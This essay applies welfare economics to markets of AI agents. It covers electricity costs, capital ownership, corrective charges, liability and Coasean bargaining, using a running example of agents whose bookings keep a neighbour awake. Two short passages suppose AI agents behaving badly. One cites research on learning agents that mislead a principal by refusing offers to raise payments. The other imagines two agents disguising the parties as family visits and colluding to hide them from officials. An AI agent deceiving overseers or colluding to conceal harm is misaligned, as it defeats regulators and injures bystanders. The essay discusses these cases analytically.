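Standard theory doesn't treat harm caused by price changes as a market failure. Prices are supposed to move when supply or demand changes, and the first welfare theorem holds however far they move. The theorem does require complete markets, including insurance against every risk. Economists have known since the 1980s that price changes can cause real inefficiency when insurance markets are missing, and few households can insure against a permanent fall in wages. But even if every risk were insurable, someone with no money couldn't pay the premium.

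Electricity is a present-day example, because AI agents run in data centres that compete with households for power. PJM runs the grid in a large part of the eastern United States. According to its independent market monitor's *Market Monitor Report* (Monitoring Analytics, 2026), data centres added $11.11 per megawatt-hour to the cost of wholesale power in the first half of 2026, bringing it to $114.50. The extra cost came from capacity auctions, which pay power stations to be available when needed. A household that uses 10 megawatt-hours a year would pay about $111 more if its supplier passed on the full amount.

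That figure may be too low for data centres because it omits their effect on energy and transmission prices (Utility Dive, 2026). But it is certainly too high for AI agents alone, because data centres also serve streaming, cloud storage and cryptocurrency.

Studies of retail prices have generally found smaller effects. *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports an estimate by researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania that data centres built between 2020 and 2025 added $1.70 per megawatt-hour to residential prices. That would cost the same household $17 a year. *Who Pays for Growth?* (Meeks, Pless and colleagues, 2026) links the arrival of data centres between 2010 and 2024 to a 2.1 percent rise in residential rates.

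By contrast, the research institute EPRI found in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) that doubling data centre capacity lowers residential electricity prices by 3.5 percent. To test whether data centres caused the fall, the researchers used a 1947 plan for the interstate highways, which helps predict where companies build data centres but should have little other effect on electricity prices today. Prices can fall because a large new customer can share the fixed costs of the grid. Meeks and colleagues found smaller price effects where utilities made fuller use of their equipment, which fits this explanation.

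The industry also disputes its share of the blame. The Data Center Coalition, whose members include OpenAI, commissioned a review from the consulting firm E3 that lists many other causes of higher bills, including inflation, wildfire prevention and the closure of power stations (Axios, *Data center industry ramps up pushback on cost claims*, 2026). *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, a literature review from Columbia University, partly supports the industry. It concludes that average prices roughly followed inflation from 2019 to 2024, and that they rose above inflation in 2025 because of regional factors, not growing demand alone.

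Much of the disagreement may be due to differences in date and place. Both EPRI and Meeks and colleagues use data that end in 2024, while Monitoring Analytics describes one grid in 2026, where capacity costs per megawatt-hour had tripled in a year. A small average increase nationwide in earlier years, or even a decrease, is compatible with a large increase on that grid.

Some of the extra cost on household bills comes from how grid spending is divided among customers, not from market prices. CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026) describes a Cornell University study of spending on four large grids. Households were responsible for just under $3.5 billion of the spending in 2025, but utilities billed them more than $16 billion. Data centres were responsible for $8.25 billion and paid about $3 billion. The researchers blame formulas that divide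 the costs of new equipment according to past consumption. Regulators could change those formulas without changing the price of power. Monitoring Analytics wants data centres to buy their capacity in a separate auction, which would also remove part of the price effect.

The Cornell researchers also found that states with the largest cost increases, such as West Virginia and Ohio, had some of the lowest reported use of generative AI. Many of the people paying more therefore get little from the technology.

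### Comparative advantage and cheaper goods

The theory of comparative advantage, on which Foresight Institute relies, seems to offer the household some hope. Suppose a robot can produce 20 units of food or clean 40 rooms in a day, while a person can produce 0.2 units of food or clean one room. The robot is far better at both. But the robot gives up 0.5 units of food for each room it cleans, while the person gives up only 0.2. Both can gain if the person does the cleaning and the robot gives them between 0.2 and 0.5 units of food per room.

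The robot's owner won't pay more than 0.5, because above that price the owner does better by having the robot clean the room. So the person can earn more by trading than by working alone and still get at most half of what she needs to live.

Even this trade might not happen. In *Dos Capital*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that people who appeal to comparative advantage tend to assume that humans will stay useful enough to benefit from it. He thinks human work could be worth nothing once employers subtract the costs of using it. In the example, if hiring and supervising the cleaner cost more than 0.3 units per room, no wage would suit both sides.

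Cheaper goods are a more promising answer. The household needs food, not a particular wage, and agents might make food cheaper too. The household used to earn twice what it needed, so even after its wage fell by three quarters, it could afford enough food if the price fell by half. If food became even cheaper, the household could end up better off than before.

Falling prices may well make food affordable for many people, but there is no guarantee that prices will fall fast enough. Growing food takes land and energy, and the owners of agents may want both for other purposes. In Coles and Hammond's model, plentiful labour doesn't make food affordable for everyone, because land still limits how much anyone can grow. A person with no income at all can't afford food at any price above zero. In reply to the investor Garry Tan, who had defended open markets over redistribution, Mowshowitz writes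 that prices may fall and quality may rise, but "anyone without enough capital starves anyway".

### Owning capital after full automation

The household would be safe if it owned an agent that earned 0.5 a day, since that would cover the food its wage doesn't. At the end of 2025, an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel started a dispute that is partly about who will own such machines.

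In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel start from Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, when production needed both capital and labour. If there are more hammers than hands to use them, an extra hammer is worth little and an extra hand is worth a lot. So as the rich accumulated capital, wages rose and returns on capital fell, which limited inequality.

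Machines that can do every job would remove this limit. An extra robot would be useful even with nobody to operate it. Capital owners' share of income, historically 20 to 40 percent in rich countries, would then rise towards 100 percent, and incomes would become roughly as unequal as ownership. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42 percent held no stocks in 2022. Many poorer people own homes, but Trammell and Patel doubt that an ordinary house would gain much value from automation. Poor countries would suffer too, because they have grown by putting underused labour to work with imported equipment. The essay concludes that without a steep, worldwide tax on capital, inequality would become extreme.

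In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) disputes both that labour's share will fall to zero and that such a tax is the only remedy. Mowshowitz reports that in the debate that followed, Albrecht argued that capital can't take all income because machines wear out, which limits how much capital can accumulate. The economist Tyler Cowen suggested that real wages could rise. Mowshowitz replies that these are models of an economy that still needs workers, while the essay's premise is an economy that doesn't.

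Whether the household can eat depends on how much food its own wage can buy, and labour's share of income doesn't determine that. If output grew a thousandfold while labour's share fell from 60 percent to 0.1 percent, workers' total income would still rise by two thirds. Labour could also keep its 60 percent while people with the wrong skills earned nothing. Neither side of the dispute can forecast with much confidence how much food the household's wage will buy.

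Mowshowitz and the essay disagree about whether inequality matters in itself. He would gladly be a thousand times richer while other people owned galaxies, although he worries that great wealth buys power. His main objection is that human property and control might not survive such a transition, which is a separate problem. He agrees that people with neither capital nor valuable labour would need redistribution or charity to live. He thinks a very small tax would be enough, because total wealth would be so large.

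### Paying for the household's food

The second welfare theorem also implies that redistribution followed by trade can reach an outcome in which everybody eats. If a government took 0.5 a day from the employer and gave it to the household, the household could buy its food at the market price, and the employer would still keep 1 unit of its saving of 1.5. The government could make the transfer in cash, in food or, for some needs, in vouchers for agent services.

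Coles and Hammond find that the landless in their model would survive if land were divided equally, or if the government taxed land rents and paid out the revenue equally to everyone. With the numbers used earlier, a tax of two thirds on rents would give each person 1 unit of food. Because the extra workers would survive, competition for jobs would drive wages to zero, but nobody would need a wage to live. Landowners would still eat 1.83 units on average, down from 2.25.

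A subsidy on the price of food, however, would save nobody. Land limits how much food there is, so the subsidy would raise the price that producers receive without lowering what buyers pay. The producers' extra income would go towards the taxes that fund the subsidy. This result depends on the assumption that land and labour must be used in fixed proportions.

The second theorem relies on transfers that people can't change by behaving differently, and real taxes are rarely like that. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to make redistribution easier in one respect, since governments would no longer need to let people keep high earnings as an incentive to work. But owners could more easily move their capital to countries with low taxes, because robot factories wouldn't need a skilled local workforce. Land can't move abroad, but natural resources currently earn only about 5 percent of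 the world's income, and Trammell and Patel think a tax on them would raise too little to contain inequality. It might still raise enough to keep people fed if the economy were very rich.

Charity might make a tax unnecessary if enough owners cared about the household. If 100 owners were each willing to give up 0.01 units of food a day to see it fed, they could together provide 1 unit, twice what the household lacks. Leaving it hungry would then no longer be Pareto efficient, because every owner would prefer that each give 0.005 units and the household be fed. But each would also prefer that the other 99 give the food, and if enough of them wait for the others, the household stays hungry.

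Coles and Hammond argue against relying on charity because of this free-rider problem and because charity takes unfair advantage of generous people. They accept that a compulsory, tax-funded welfare programme may not be the best solution, but nobody has found a better one, and starving people need help now.

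## Charging for harm to bystanders

Economists have studied problems like the downstairs neighbour's for about a century. They regard harm to bystanders as a market defect with several remedies. When factory smoke blackened towns, governments could make the owners burn coal more cleanly while everyone went on buying what the factories made. On this view, if trade among AI agents harms bystanders, we should correct their markets rather than reject them.

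Someone who holds this view can accept the whole example of A, B and C but reply that it leaves out the government. Agents might even be easier to correct than people, because a landlord may overlook a small charge on late-night noise, while an agent that compares costs can include it in every booking from the day it takes effect.

### Pigou's charge

The British economist Arthur Pigou gave the classic account in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). He describes a person who provides a paid service to another and, in doing so, harms third parties who cannot make the provider compensate them. His examples include a landowner who keeps game and whose rabbits overrun the farm next door, and a factory owner who builds in a residential district and spoils it for nearby residents.

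Pigou compared what an investment yields to the investor with what it yields to society. Where the investor's yield is larger, people invest too much. He pointed out that when rabbits from one person's land damage a neighbour's, the two can settle the damage through the rent if they are landlord and tenant. Without a contract, they have no terms to adjust. When A's service to B harms a stranger, A and B can't fix the problem by rewriting their contract, because the stranger isn't part of it. But the state can tax the harmful activity, or subsidize one that benefits strangers.

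A corrective charge equals the harm that each additional unit of an activity does. Suppose a landlord can let a flat for parties on up to four nights a week. The first night earns him 8, the second 6, the third 4 and the fourth 2, and each night costs his neighbour 5. Without a charge he lets all four nights and earns 20, which is also what the neighbour loses. With a charge of 5 a night he lets only two, because a third would earn 4 and cost him 5. Guests then pay 14 and the neighbour loses 10, so the earnings exceed the harm by 4, before counting the charge. To set the charge, the government needs to know what a party night costs the neighbour, but not what guests will pay.

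The charge still leaves two noisy nights. Pigou's method is meant to achieve the largest total, and a complete ban would cost the landlord 14 to spare the neighbour 10.

Pigou meant his corrective charge for bystanders like C, and he left out harm that reaches people through prices. When a better machine makes a product cheaper, he thought it a fallacy to count the losses of people who own old machines as a cost to society. By the same reasoning, the household whose wage fell when agents took over its work would have no claim to a corrective charge.

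### Externalities as missing markets

In *The Organization of Economic Activity*, Arrow (1969) described this kind of harm as a missing market. Berta's history of the concept traces this definition of an externality to Arrow's paper.

Arrow treats every effect of one person's consumption on another person as a separate good, so C could buy "quiet in C's bedroom, supplied by A". With n people and m ordinary goods, there are n × n × m of these new goods, so a town of 1,000 people with 100 ordinary goods would need 100 million prices. If each new good had a competitive market, the first welfare theorem would apply again and trade would be Pareto efficient, even counting side effects.

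Most of these markets can't form. A seller has to be able to withhold the good from people who don't pay, and nobody can supply clean air to one resident and not to the next. Even where withholding is possible, each good has only one buyer and one seller. Arrow imagines a lighthouse with only one ship in range at a time. The keeper could switch off the light for a ship that hasn't paid, but would still have to haggle with the captain because there is no competition to set the price. Finding out the terms of a deal also takes time and money. Arrow treats a missing market as the extreme case of transaction costs, where trading costs so much that nobody does it.

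In the example, C would pay something for quiet, but A receives nothing for supplying it. A charge on noise stands in for the missing price. Arrow thought the state could have a special role because its power to compel people saves on the cost of reaching agreements. He also warned that whatever replaces a market has its own costs, such as the studies officials need to learn what people want when there are no purchases to observe.

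### Charging A and B

As before, A and B each earn 3 points in a week when both keep their word, and C loses 10 points only in those weeks.

Suppose the government charges 10 points for each such week and splits the bill equally between the two agents. Each agent then gets 3 − 5 = −2. They could get 1 each by cheating each other, so they stop the parties no matter how patient they are. With no parties, C can sleep and nobody pays the charge.

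If the charge is only 3, each agent pays 1.5 and keeps 1.5. The earlier condition for an agent that bears an extra weekly cost p, δ ≥ (2 + p)/4, then becomes δ ≥ 7/8. Agents can therefore continue the parties if they value next week at least seven eighths as much as this week. For a charge of t, p is t/2 and the condition is δ ≥ (4 + t)/8.

| Charge for a week of parties | What each agent keeps | Discount factor needed to continue |
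|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 7/8 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | −2 | none is high enough |

If agents discount the future at all, a charge of 4 or more ends the parties. An official who estimates C's loss at 6 instead of 10 will therefore still stop the noise, but an estimate of 3 would let it continue.

Sometimes 3 would be the right charge. If C were a heavy sleeper who lost only 3 points a week, the parties would leave the three of them with 3 in total, compared with 2 when the agents cheat each other. A follower of Pigou would then want the parties to continue, and C would keep losing 3 points a week.

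### Liability and direct limits

A court can have the same effect as a tax. If C can sue for 10 points after each week of parties, A and B owe the same amount as they would under the tax, but C receives the money. Whether she wins depends partly on what she has to prove. Under a negligence rule, she has to show that somebody failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, whoever caused the harm pays for it, even if they were careful.

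Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, explains that developers and the firms that deploy AI agents can't fully anticipate what the agents will do, and that wide use is bound to cause some harm because agents' decisions are imperfect. He asks whether developers and deployers should be liable in tort, the branch of law that makes people compensate those they wrong. An owner who could not have foreseen what an agent did may well look blameless under a negligence rule, so the victim would get nothing. Under strict liability, the owner must pay for all the harm even if nobody could have predicted the particular accident, and so has a reason to choose a safer agent or use it less.

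Governments can also limit the activity directly, for example with quiet hours or a cap on the number of party weekends. Pigou favoured direct control where many people's decisions affect one another in complicated ways. He thought separate speculators could no more be expected to produce a well-planned town than artists who each paint one square inch could be expected to produce a good picture. With a limit, nobody has to put a price on sleep, but the same rule applies to every flat, including those with walls thick enough that a party disturbs nobody.

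### Greenwald and Stiglitz on how common failures are

Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986), in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*, found that such defects are normal in markets, so governments can't repair just a few and leave everything else alone. Where people lack information or can't insure against every risk, which is true of "for practical purposes, all economies", some tax or subsidy could almost always make everyone better off.

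They use a simple test. Take an economy without taxes and introduce a very small one. At the same time, give or take just enough money from each household to leave it exactly as well off as before. If the government has money left over, the economy was not efficient, because the government could share out the surplus and make everybody better off. The change in the government's surplus is

dR/dt = Π − B.

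Here Π is the change in firms' profits, and B is the change in the compensation that households need. Both count only effects that don't reach people through prices or their own purchases. A tax on noisy lettings reduces the noise, so C needs less compensation, B is negative and the government has money left over. In an efficient economy, Π − B must be zero for every possible tax, which Greenwald and Stiglitz consider very unlikely once such effects exist.

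They show that poor information creates many effects of this kind besides the obvious one, pollution. Suppose employers can't judge individual applicants before hiring and know only their average quality. If a change in wages puts off the best applicants, the average falls and every employer is worse off. Any small tax that raises average quality then produces a net gain. People choosing between AI agents whose quality they can't check might be in much the same position.

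In another of the paper's examples, drivers with accident insurance take too little care because they don't bear the full cost of a crash. A small tax on alcohol helps if it reduces accidents. The government should keep raising the tax until the loss from a further increase, which discourages harmless drinking, is as large as the gain from fewer crashes.

This result helps both sides of the argument about agent markets. Defenders can point out that any market with human traders fails in the same way. But they can no longer assume that uncorrected trade is normally efficient and demand special proof of each exception. *The Invisible Hand and Modern Welfare Economics* (Stiglitz, 1991) reviews what the result means for both welfare theorems. Greenwald and Stiglitz also admit that their method has limits, since a quota may sometimes help where no simple tax can.

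### Paying learning agents to pollute less

A charge works on A and B because they know their payoffs and respond sensibly. Many AI agents learn by trial and error, and a government may have to learn how they react. The preprint *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) studies this situation mathematically.

In Helou's model, an agent moves through a series of situations, and its choices affect both its own reward and that of a principal, such as an insurer or a platform. Before each choice, the principal announces a payment for every available action. The agent receives its own reward plus the payment, which the principal pays.

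The principal first estimates the smallest payment that will get the agent to take each action. It offers a fixed amount for a while, observes how often the agent accepts, and raises or lowers the offer accordingly. Once it has good estimates, it uses the payments to steer the agent while learning which actions are best for the two of them together. Helou proves that the average gap between actual and best possible welfare shrinks towards zero as the interaction continues.

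The theorem requires every situation to arise often enough for the principal to learn about it. It also requires the agent's average loss from mistakes to shrink towards zero whatever payments the principal offers. This second condition seems to exclude an agent that turns down good offers for a long time to drive up the price. Helou cites research on agents that mislead a principal in this way. Because the result concerns the long run, it puts no fixed limit on the harm done while the principal is learning.

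Helou also ran a simulation in which an agent could reach its goal by a fast, polluting route or a slower detour that reduced pollution. The agent mostly chose the fast route without payments, but a subsidy for the detour reduced pollution and raised total welfare. This supports the idea that payments can correct a learning agent's behavior, but the subsidy was fixed in advance, so the simulation didn't test the two-stage procedure in the theorem.

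Welfare in this paper means the agent's reward plus the principal's. The pollution in the simulation harms the principal, so the principal has a reason to pay to reduce it. If C were the principal, she could offer A and B 2 points each to give up the parties, giving up 4 points to avoid losing 10. But if B were the principal and A the agent, the same procedure would steer A towards the parties, because they are worth 6 to the two of them and welfare would not include C's loss. To protect her, a regulator would have to act as principal and count her loss as its own.

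The payments in the model also go only to the agent. They resemble Pigou's bounties more than his taxes, because they pay the polluter to stop. This may change the agent's behaviour just as effectively, but someone else has to fund the payments.

### Heath's rule against profiting from market failures

The philosopher Joseph Heath has proposed that managers follow the rule "Do not exploit market failures," which firms could adopt without waiting for a tax. As Endörfer and Larue (2024) explain in *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, Heath starts from the fact that people tolerate aggressive competition in business that they would condemn elsewhere. He thinks they are right to do so because competition, under the right conditions, leads to Pareto efficient results. A firm that makes money because those conditions have broken down can't use this justification.

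Heath's more specific instructions to firms include minimising negative externalities and not opposing regulation that corrects market imperfections, according to a review of his book *Morality, Competition, and the Firm*. *The Implicit Morality of the Market and Joseph Heath's Market Failures Approach* (Cohen and Peterson, 2019) describes his business ethics as a combination of regulation and norms that go beyond what the law requires.

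Heath addresses the rule to managers, but Endörfer and Larue argue that it has to apply to everyone in the market, because markets would still be inefficient if all the other traders exploited market failures. Their version would also cover AI agents, or at least the people who instruct them.

An agent could follow the rule in simple cases. A's owner could tell A to deduct 10 points from the value of any booking that will keep the neighbour awake, and A would then turn down the parties. It could also check for complaints before every booking, which a busy manager might not do. Harder cases are a problem for both people and agents. Endörfer and Larue object that traders would have to act as they would in a perfect market, but without the information such a market provides. An agent would need to know how much every affected stranger minds the harm.

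When full efficiency is out of reach, Heath asks instead that traders make deals that benefit both sides. Endörfer and Larue think this asks too little, and the example supports them, since the party bookings benefit both A and B. They would add the constraints that traders must not discriminate on grounds such as race or sex, and must not exploit market failures that foreseeably cause significant harm. An agent could follow the second constraint more easily than the full rule, because it would have to recognise serious harm but not calculate its exact price. The agent would still miss harm that, on Herbosch's account, nobody can anticipate.

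Endörfer and Larue also point out that Heath's rule, like Pigou's charge, doesn't cover harm through prices, even when a competitor loses her income and starves.

Something must also make traders follow the rule. If A refuses the parties, it earns less, and its owner may replace it with a less scrupulous agent. B can also take its guests to another flat, perhaps above another light sleeper. Heath might reply that the market does contain a reason to protect C, because his rule comes from the purpose of markets. But that purpose, efficiency, is society's reason for allowing markets, while A and B trade to earn points. The rule matters precisely when they could earn more by breaking it.

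Arrow suggested that moral codes may be society's way of making up for market failures, and that they work because people absorb them without a formal agreement. If so, developers would have to teach these codes to agents, as parents and teachers do with children, at some cost to whoever profits from the agents.

### Noticing the harm and tracing it to an agent

A charge or a lawsuit is useless until someone notices the harm and finds out who caused it. C will notice the noise, and an official can probably find the flat. Other harms are much harder to trace. If thousands of delivery agents each send one more van down the same street, a resident may develop asthma even though no single agent made a noticeable difference. In *Four Characterizations of Constrained Pareto Efficiency in Continuum Economies with Widespread Externalities*, Hammond (1994) calls a harm "widespread" when each person's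 contribution to it is negligible. He gives greenhouse gases and traffic congestion as examples, and thinks most externalities are probably of this kind.

Even with a single suspect, an outside observer may see only the combined result of a decision and bad luck. In Arrow's example, an insurer knows that a house has burned down but can't tell, without an investigation, whether the owner was careless. When several agents are involved, there are more decisions to examine. One agent may recommend the flat, another accept the booking and a third send the door code, without any one of them having arranged the party.

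Good records would help an investigator find out which of the three agents knew about the party. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, propose what they call decision–action lineage, an auditable chain that runs from the data an agent used, through its decision and action, to the effect. The chain includes an entry for each handover between agents. But somebody still has to enter the effect on C, who doesn't use any of these systems, and if she never complains, the records may list all three transactions as successful.

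Governments can avoid some of the work of tracing harm to individuals by taxing a whole category of goods or activities. Pigou mentions the British duty on petrol, which makes motorists pay for wear on the roads without anyone working out how much damage each car did. Greenwald and Stiglitz's alcohol tax works the same way. The drawback is that harmless users pay too, such as people who drink at home and never drive. Pigou rejected a special tax on foreign investment because only some foreign investments did the damage he had in mind. A flat tax on every holiday booking would charge a quiet couple as much as a party of twelve, and would give the owner no reason to prefer the couple.

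An otherwise correct charge is also weaker when officials miss some of the parties. If they discover only three in ten weeks of parties, a charge of 10 costs the agents 3 a week on average, and patient agents can carry on. To make up for the weeks they miss, officials would have to charge about 33 each time they catch a party, which works only if the agents' owners can pay it.

The agents' trust in each other may make detection even harder. Once there is a charge, A and B both gain from hiding the parties, for example by recording each one as a family visit. Either could report the other, but if they are patient, they have the same reason to keep this secret as to keep their other promises.

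### Measuring lost sleep in money

Officials who find the parties still need a figure for C's loss. Economists often measure a harm by what the victim would pay to avoid it, so the figure depends partly on C's income. Suppose that after rent and food she could spend at most 3 points a week on a quiet flat. The officials then set the charge at 3, and A and B can go on with the parties. A richer woman who lost as much sleep might offer 10, and a charge of 10 would stop the parties.

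The noise would even seem worthwhile by the official's figures. The agents earn 6 and C loses 3 by this measure, for a net gain of 3, which is more than the 2 the agents would earn by cheating each other. The man with a toothache and two dollars would have the same problem if a trade harmed his teeth.

Defenders of corrective charges can reply that the official should give some people's money more weight. Greenwald and Stiglitz note that the formulas for the best taxes should do this when a government can't use separate transfers to offset the effects on different households. If the official multiplies C's 3 points by 10/3, the charge is back at 10. This repair seems reasonable, but the official can't work out the weight from C's willingness to pay, so someone has to decide how much a poor person's lost sleep should count.

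The official could instead ask how much money C would want to put up with the noise. Her income doesn't limit that amount, so it may be far higher. Which question the official should ask depends partly on whether C has a right to quiet.

### Who receives the charge

A corrective charge changes the behaviour of whoever pays it, regardless of where the money goes. In Pigou's example, the revenue from Britain's petrol duty went to road upkeep. In the landlord's case, two nights of parties remain after the charge, so the treasury collects 10 and the neighbour still loses 10. She is better off than with four nights of parties, but nobody has compensated her for the remaining two.

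Economists see a reason not to always compensate victims in full. Arrow observes that any system that insures people against bad outcomes also weakens their reason to avoid them. If C receives money for every sleepless night, she has less reason to buy cheap earplugs or move her bed to the back of the flat. That may justify paying her somewhat less than her full loss, but hardly paying her nothing.

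If the charge is high enough to end the parties, where the money goes doesn't matter to C. It matters a good deal with a charge of 3, because she loses 10 a week while the treasury collects 3. Even if the government gave her all of it, she would still be 7 points short. Pigou's theory is about getting the total right, and a legislature or a court has to decide separately whether to compensate her.

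### Who sets the charge

A and B can't remove the harm by changing their own contract, so a government has to impose the charge. Trade doesn't determine how high that charge should be. Suppose a town issues permits for a fixed number of noisy nights and lets agents trade them. Trading will tend to move the permits to whoever values them most, but Hammond shows that no amount of trading determines how many permits the town should issue.

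To set the ideal noise limit, the town needs to know how much residents mind the noise, and only they know. If residents must pay for quiet according to how much they say they want it, each has a reason to understate how much they want it and let the neighbours pay. Hammond concludes that private information of this kind rules out the ideal solution in almost every case. A town can still choose a rough limit that is better than none, and most real noise rules are probably like this.

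Politics can prevent even a rough limit from being adopted. Greenwald and Stiglitz say in a note that they ignore how a government would adopt their taxes, and that critics may therefore doubt whether the improvement is really possible. In the example, a charge of 10 would cost A and B 2 points each a week, so their owners would be willing to spend up to 4 a week in total to prevent it. C has 10 at stake but only 3 to spend. Heath's rule would forbid the owners to oppose the charge, but they would lose money by obeying the rule.

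## Giving outsiders rights to bargain with

An official who sets a noise charge has to estimate what C's sleep is worth, and A and B's owners have reason to lobby for a low estimate. Some economists would avoid the estimate by giving C a legal right to quiet, which she could keep or sell at a price she chose. She could then reward the traders by agreeing or punish them by refusing. If AI agents made bargaining almost free, perhaps everyone affected by a trade could become a party to it.

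### Coase's farmer and cattle-raiser

The idea goes back to Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). Coase complained that Pigou's followers asked only how to restrain whoever causes a harm, when restraining people harms them too. If the law stops the parties, A and B's combined earnings fall by 4 points a week, from 6 to 2. Coase would ask whether that loss is more serious than the harm the parties cause.

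In his main example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a farmer's unfenced land. One steer destroys $1 worth of crops a year, two destroy $3, three destroy $6 and four destroy $10, so the third steer adds $3 to the damage. Suppose this steer would earn the rancher $2 after his other costs. If he is liable for damage, he won't keep it, because he would owe another $3 in compensation. If he isn't liable, the farmer will pay up to $3 to be rid of it, and the rancher does better by accepting, say, $2.50 than by earning $2. Either way, he has two steers. If the third steer would earn him $4, he keeps it under both rules, so in both cases the law determines who pays whom but not the size of the herd.

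Bargainers can also find solutions that a simple rule would miss. Coase describes a field that earns the farmer $2 a year, while the rancher has to pay $3 for the crops his cattle destroy there. Both are better off if the rancher pays the farmer between $2 and $3 to leave the field unplanted. Similarly, suppose C has a right to quiet and soundproofing her bedroom costs 3 points a week. A and B can pay for the soundproofing and still gain 1 point from the parties, which no longer disturb C's sleep.

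All this assumes that bargaining costs nothing, which Coase called "a very unrealistic assumption". People have to find one another, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. When these costs prevent a deal, the initial legal rule determines what happens. Coase thought government regulation might then do better than the market, especially when smoke affects many people. But he also believed economists tended to overestimate the advantages of regulation.

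Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, describes how this argument won over the economists at the University of Chicago. About twenty of them spent an evening arguing with Coase at a colleague's house. One of them, George Stigler, recalled that the group began with 20 votes for Pigou and one for Coase, and ended with 21 for Coase. Nobody actually voted, but Coase thought the story captured the mood. Stigler later named the result the Coase theorem. Coase had intended the world of free bargaining as a useful fiction, and spent about two thirds of his article on the real world.

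Economists have since stated the theorem in dozens of ways, many of them inconsistent. Medema offers a two-part version that he considers valid. First, if people are rational and bargaining is free, they will reach an efficient outcome whoever holds the rights at first. Second, who holds the rights will make no difference to which outcome they reach only if further conditions are met, including that a lack of wealth doesn't limit what people can offer for the things they value.

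### What C can pay and what she will accept

Suppose A and B have the right to hold parties. They gain 4 points a week from them, so they will stop for any payment above 4, and C would gain from paying anything below 10. At a price of 7, both sides are 3 points better off than with the parties. C can sleep, but she has to pay A and B 7 points a week not to keep her awake.

If C has only 2 points a week to spare, she can't make an acceptable offer, so the parties continue and nobody compensates her. Coase's farmer can sell the crops he saves to pay the rancher, but C can't sell the sleep she saves. Block (1977), in *Coase and Demsetz on Private Property Rights*, objected that Coase had overlooked "psychic income", meaning satisfaction that doesn't come as money.

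Now suppose that C has a right to quiet. A and B can offer her at most 4 points, and she wants at least 10, so the parties stop. C's poverty doesn't matter here, because she doesn't have to buy anything. But if she is behind on rent and badly needs cash, she may sell a week of quiet for 3 points, which leaves A and B with 1 point of their gain.

| Who holds the right | C's situation | What happens |
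|---|---|---|
| A and B | She can pay more than 4 | She pays, and the parties stop |
| A and B | She has only 2 | The parties continue, and she receives nothing |
| C | She can afford to refuse | The parties stop, and nobody pays |
| C | She needs cash and sells for 3 | The parties continue, and she receives 3 |

All four outcomes are Pareto efficient, as the first part of Medema's theorem implies. The second part fails because C's wealth limits what she can offer. When she has 2 points, whether she sleeps depends on who holds the right.

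A defender of bargaining could say that C chose to sell at 3 because she needed the money more than the sleep, and that banning the sale would leave her with a quiet flat but unable to pay her rent. This seems correct. The right to quiet also did her some good, because without it she would have lost the same sleep and been paid nothing. But it didn't protect her from the noise. Raising her income would probably help her more than banning the sale.

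In *Toward a Theory of Property Rights*, Demsetz (1967) considers a farmer who only just breaks even and so can't pay the rancher to keep fewer cattle. Demsetz argues that the rancher would find it profitable to buy the farm, and would then bear the crop damage himself. A's owner could likewise buy C's flat and rent it to her, and would then lose any extra rent she would pay for quiet. But C would add at most 2 points to her rent, while the parties are worth 4 to A and B together, so A's owner does better with the parties if B shares some of its gain.

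### How new property rights arise

Someone must first give C the right. Demsetz argued that property rights develop when their gains come to exceed their costs, often because of new technology or new markets. His evidence comes from Indigenous hunters around Quebec. When they hunted mainly for food, each hunter left slightly less game for the others, but the effect was too small to be worth controlling. The fur trade made the animals much more valuable, and hunting increased. By the early eighteenth century, families were beginning to hunt in separate territories. Some families on the Labrador Peninsula divided their land into quarters and hunted in a different quarter each year so the animals could recover. No similar rights developed on the south-western plains, where the animals had less commercial value and roamed too widely to be kept within one territory.

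By making bargaining cheap, AI agents could make new property rights worthwhile, as the fur trade did. A right to sell quiet by the hour is almost worthless if each sale requires a lawyer, but it could be valuable if an agent can arrange the sale for a fraction of a cent. Demsetz's theory suggests that courts and customs would gradually recognise such rights.

The hunters, however, were creating rights for themselves, so their history doesn't show that people who profit from a harm will give rights to those who suffer it. One of their rules did help people with nothing to trade, because they didn't have to give anything in exchange. A starving hunter could kill and eat another family's beaver if he left the fur and the tail.

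Demsetz also applied his theory to slavery. If slaves can buy their freedom, he argued, an owner who keeps them gives up the money they would have paid, and so takes the cost of slavery into account. If the law instead makes everyone free, employers have to pay wages high enough to attract workers. Demsetz held that the cost enters the decision in both cases, although wealth is distributed differently. But under the first rule, an owner can consider a slave's offer and keep him enslaved because it is too low, so taking a cost into account in this sense doesn't protect someone who can't pay.

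### Krier's delivery truck

Seb Krier argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that AI agents could remove most of the costs that prevent Coase's bargains. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He accepts Greenwald and Stiglitz's finding that externalities are everywhere, but he thinks governments are bad at correcting them because officials can't know how much each household minds each nuisance. A personal agent could learn that its user tolerates loud music on Saturdays but not Sundays, and could negotiate with millions of other agents on that basis.

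In his main example, a delivery truck's agent is planning a route past the home of a child with asthma. The family's agent announces a high price for driving a diesel truck down the street. The truck's agent compares this "clean air fee" with the cost of a detour and chooses the cheaper option. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital, everyone's agents drop the price so she can get through. Unlike a ban on trucks, which would treat every journey alike, the fee lets through any truck whose trip is worth more than the harm it does to residents.

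Krier assumes in this example that the residents hold the right to clean air. Suppose the detour costs the truck's owner $2 and the family values clean air at $3 per truck. If the family holds the right, it asks for $3 and the truck takes the detour. If the truck's owner holds the right, the family has to pay at least $2 to keep the truck away, or at least $80 a day for 40 trucks. The agents would negotiate equally well in both cases.

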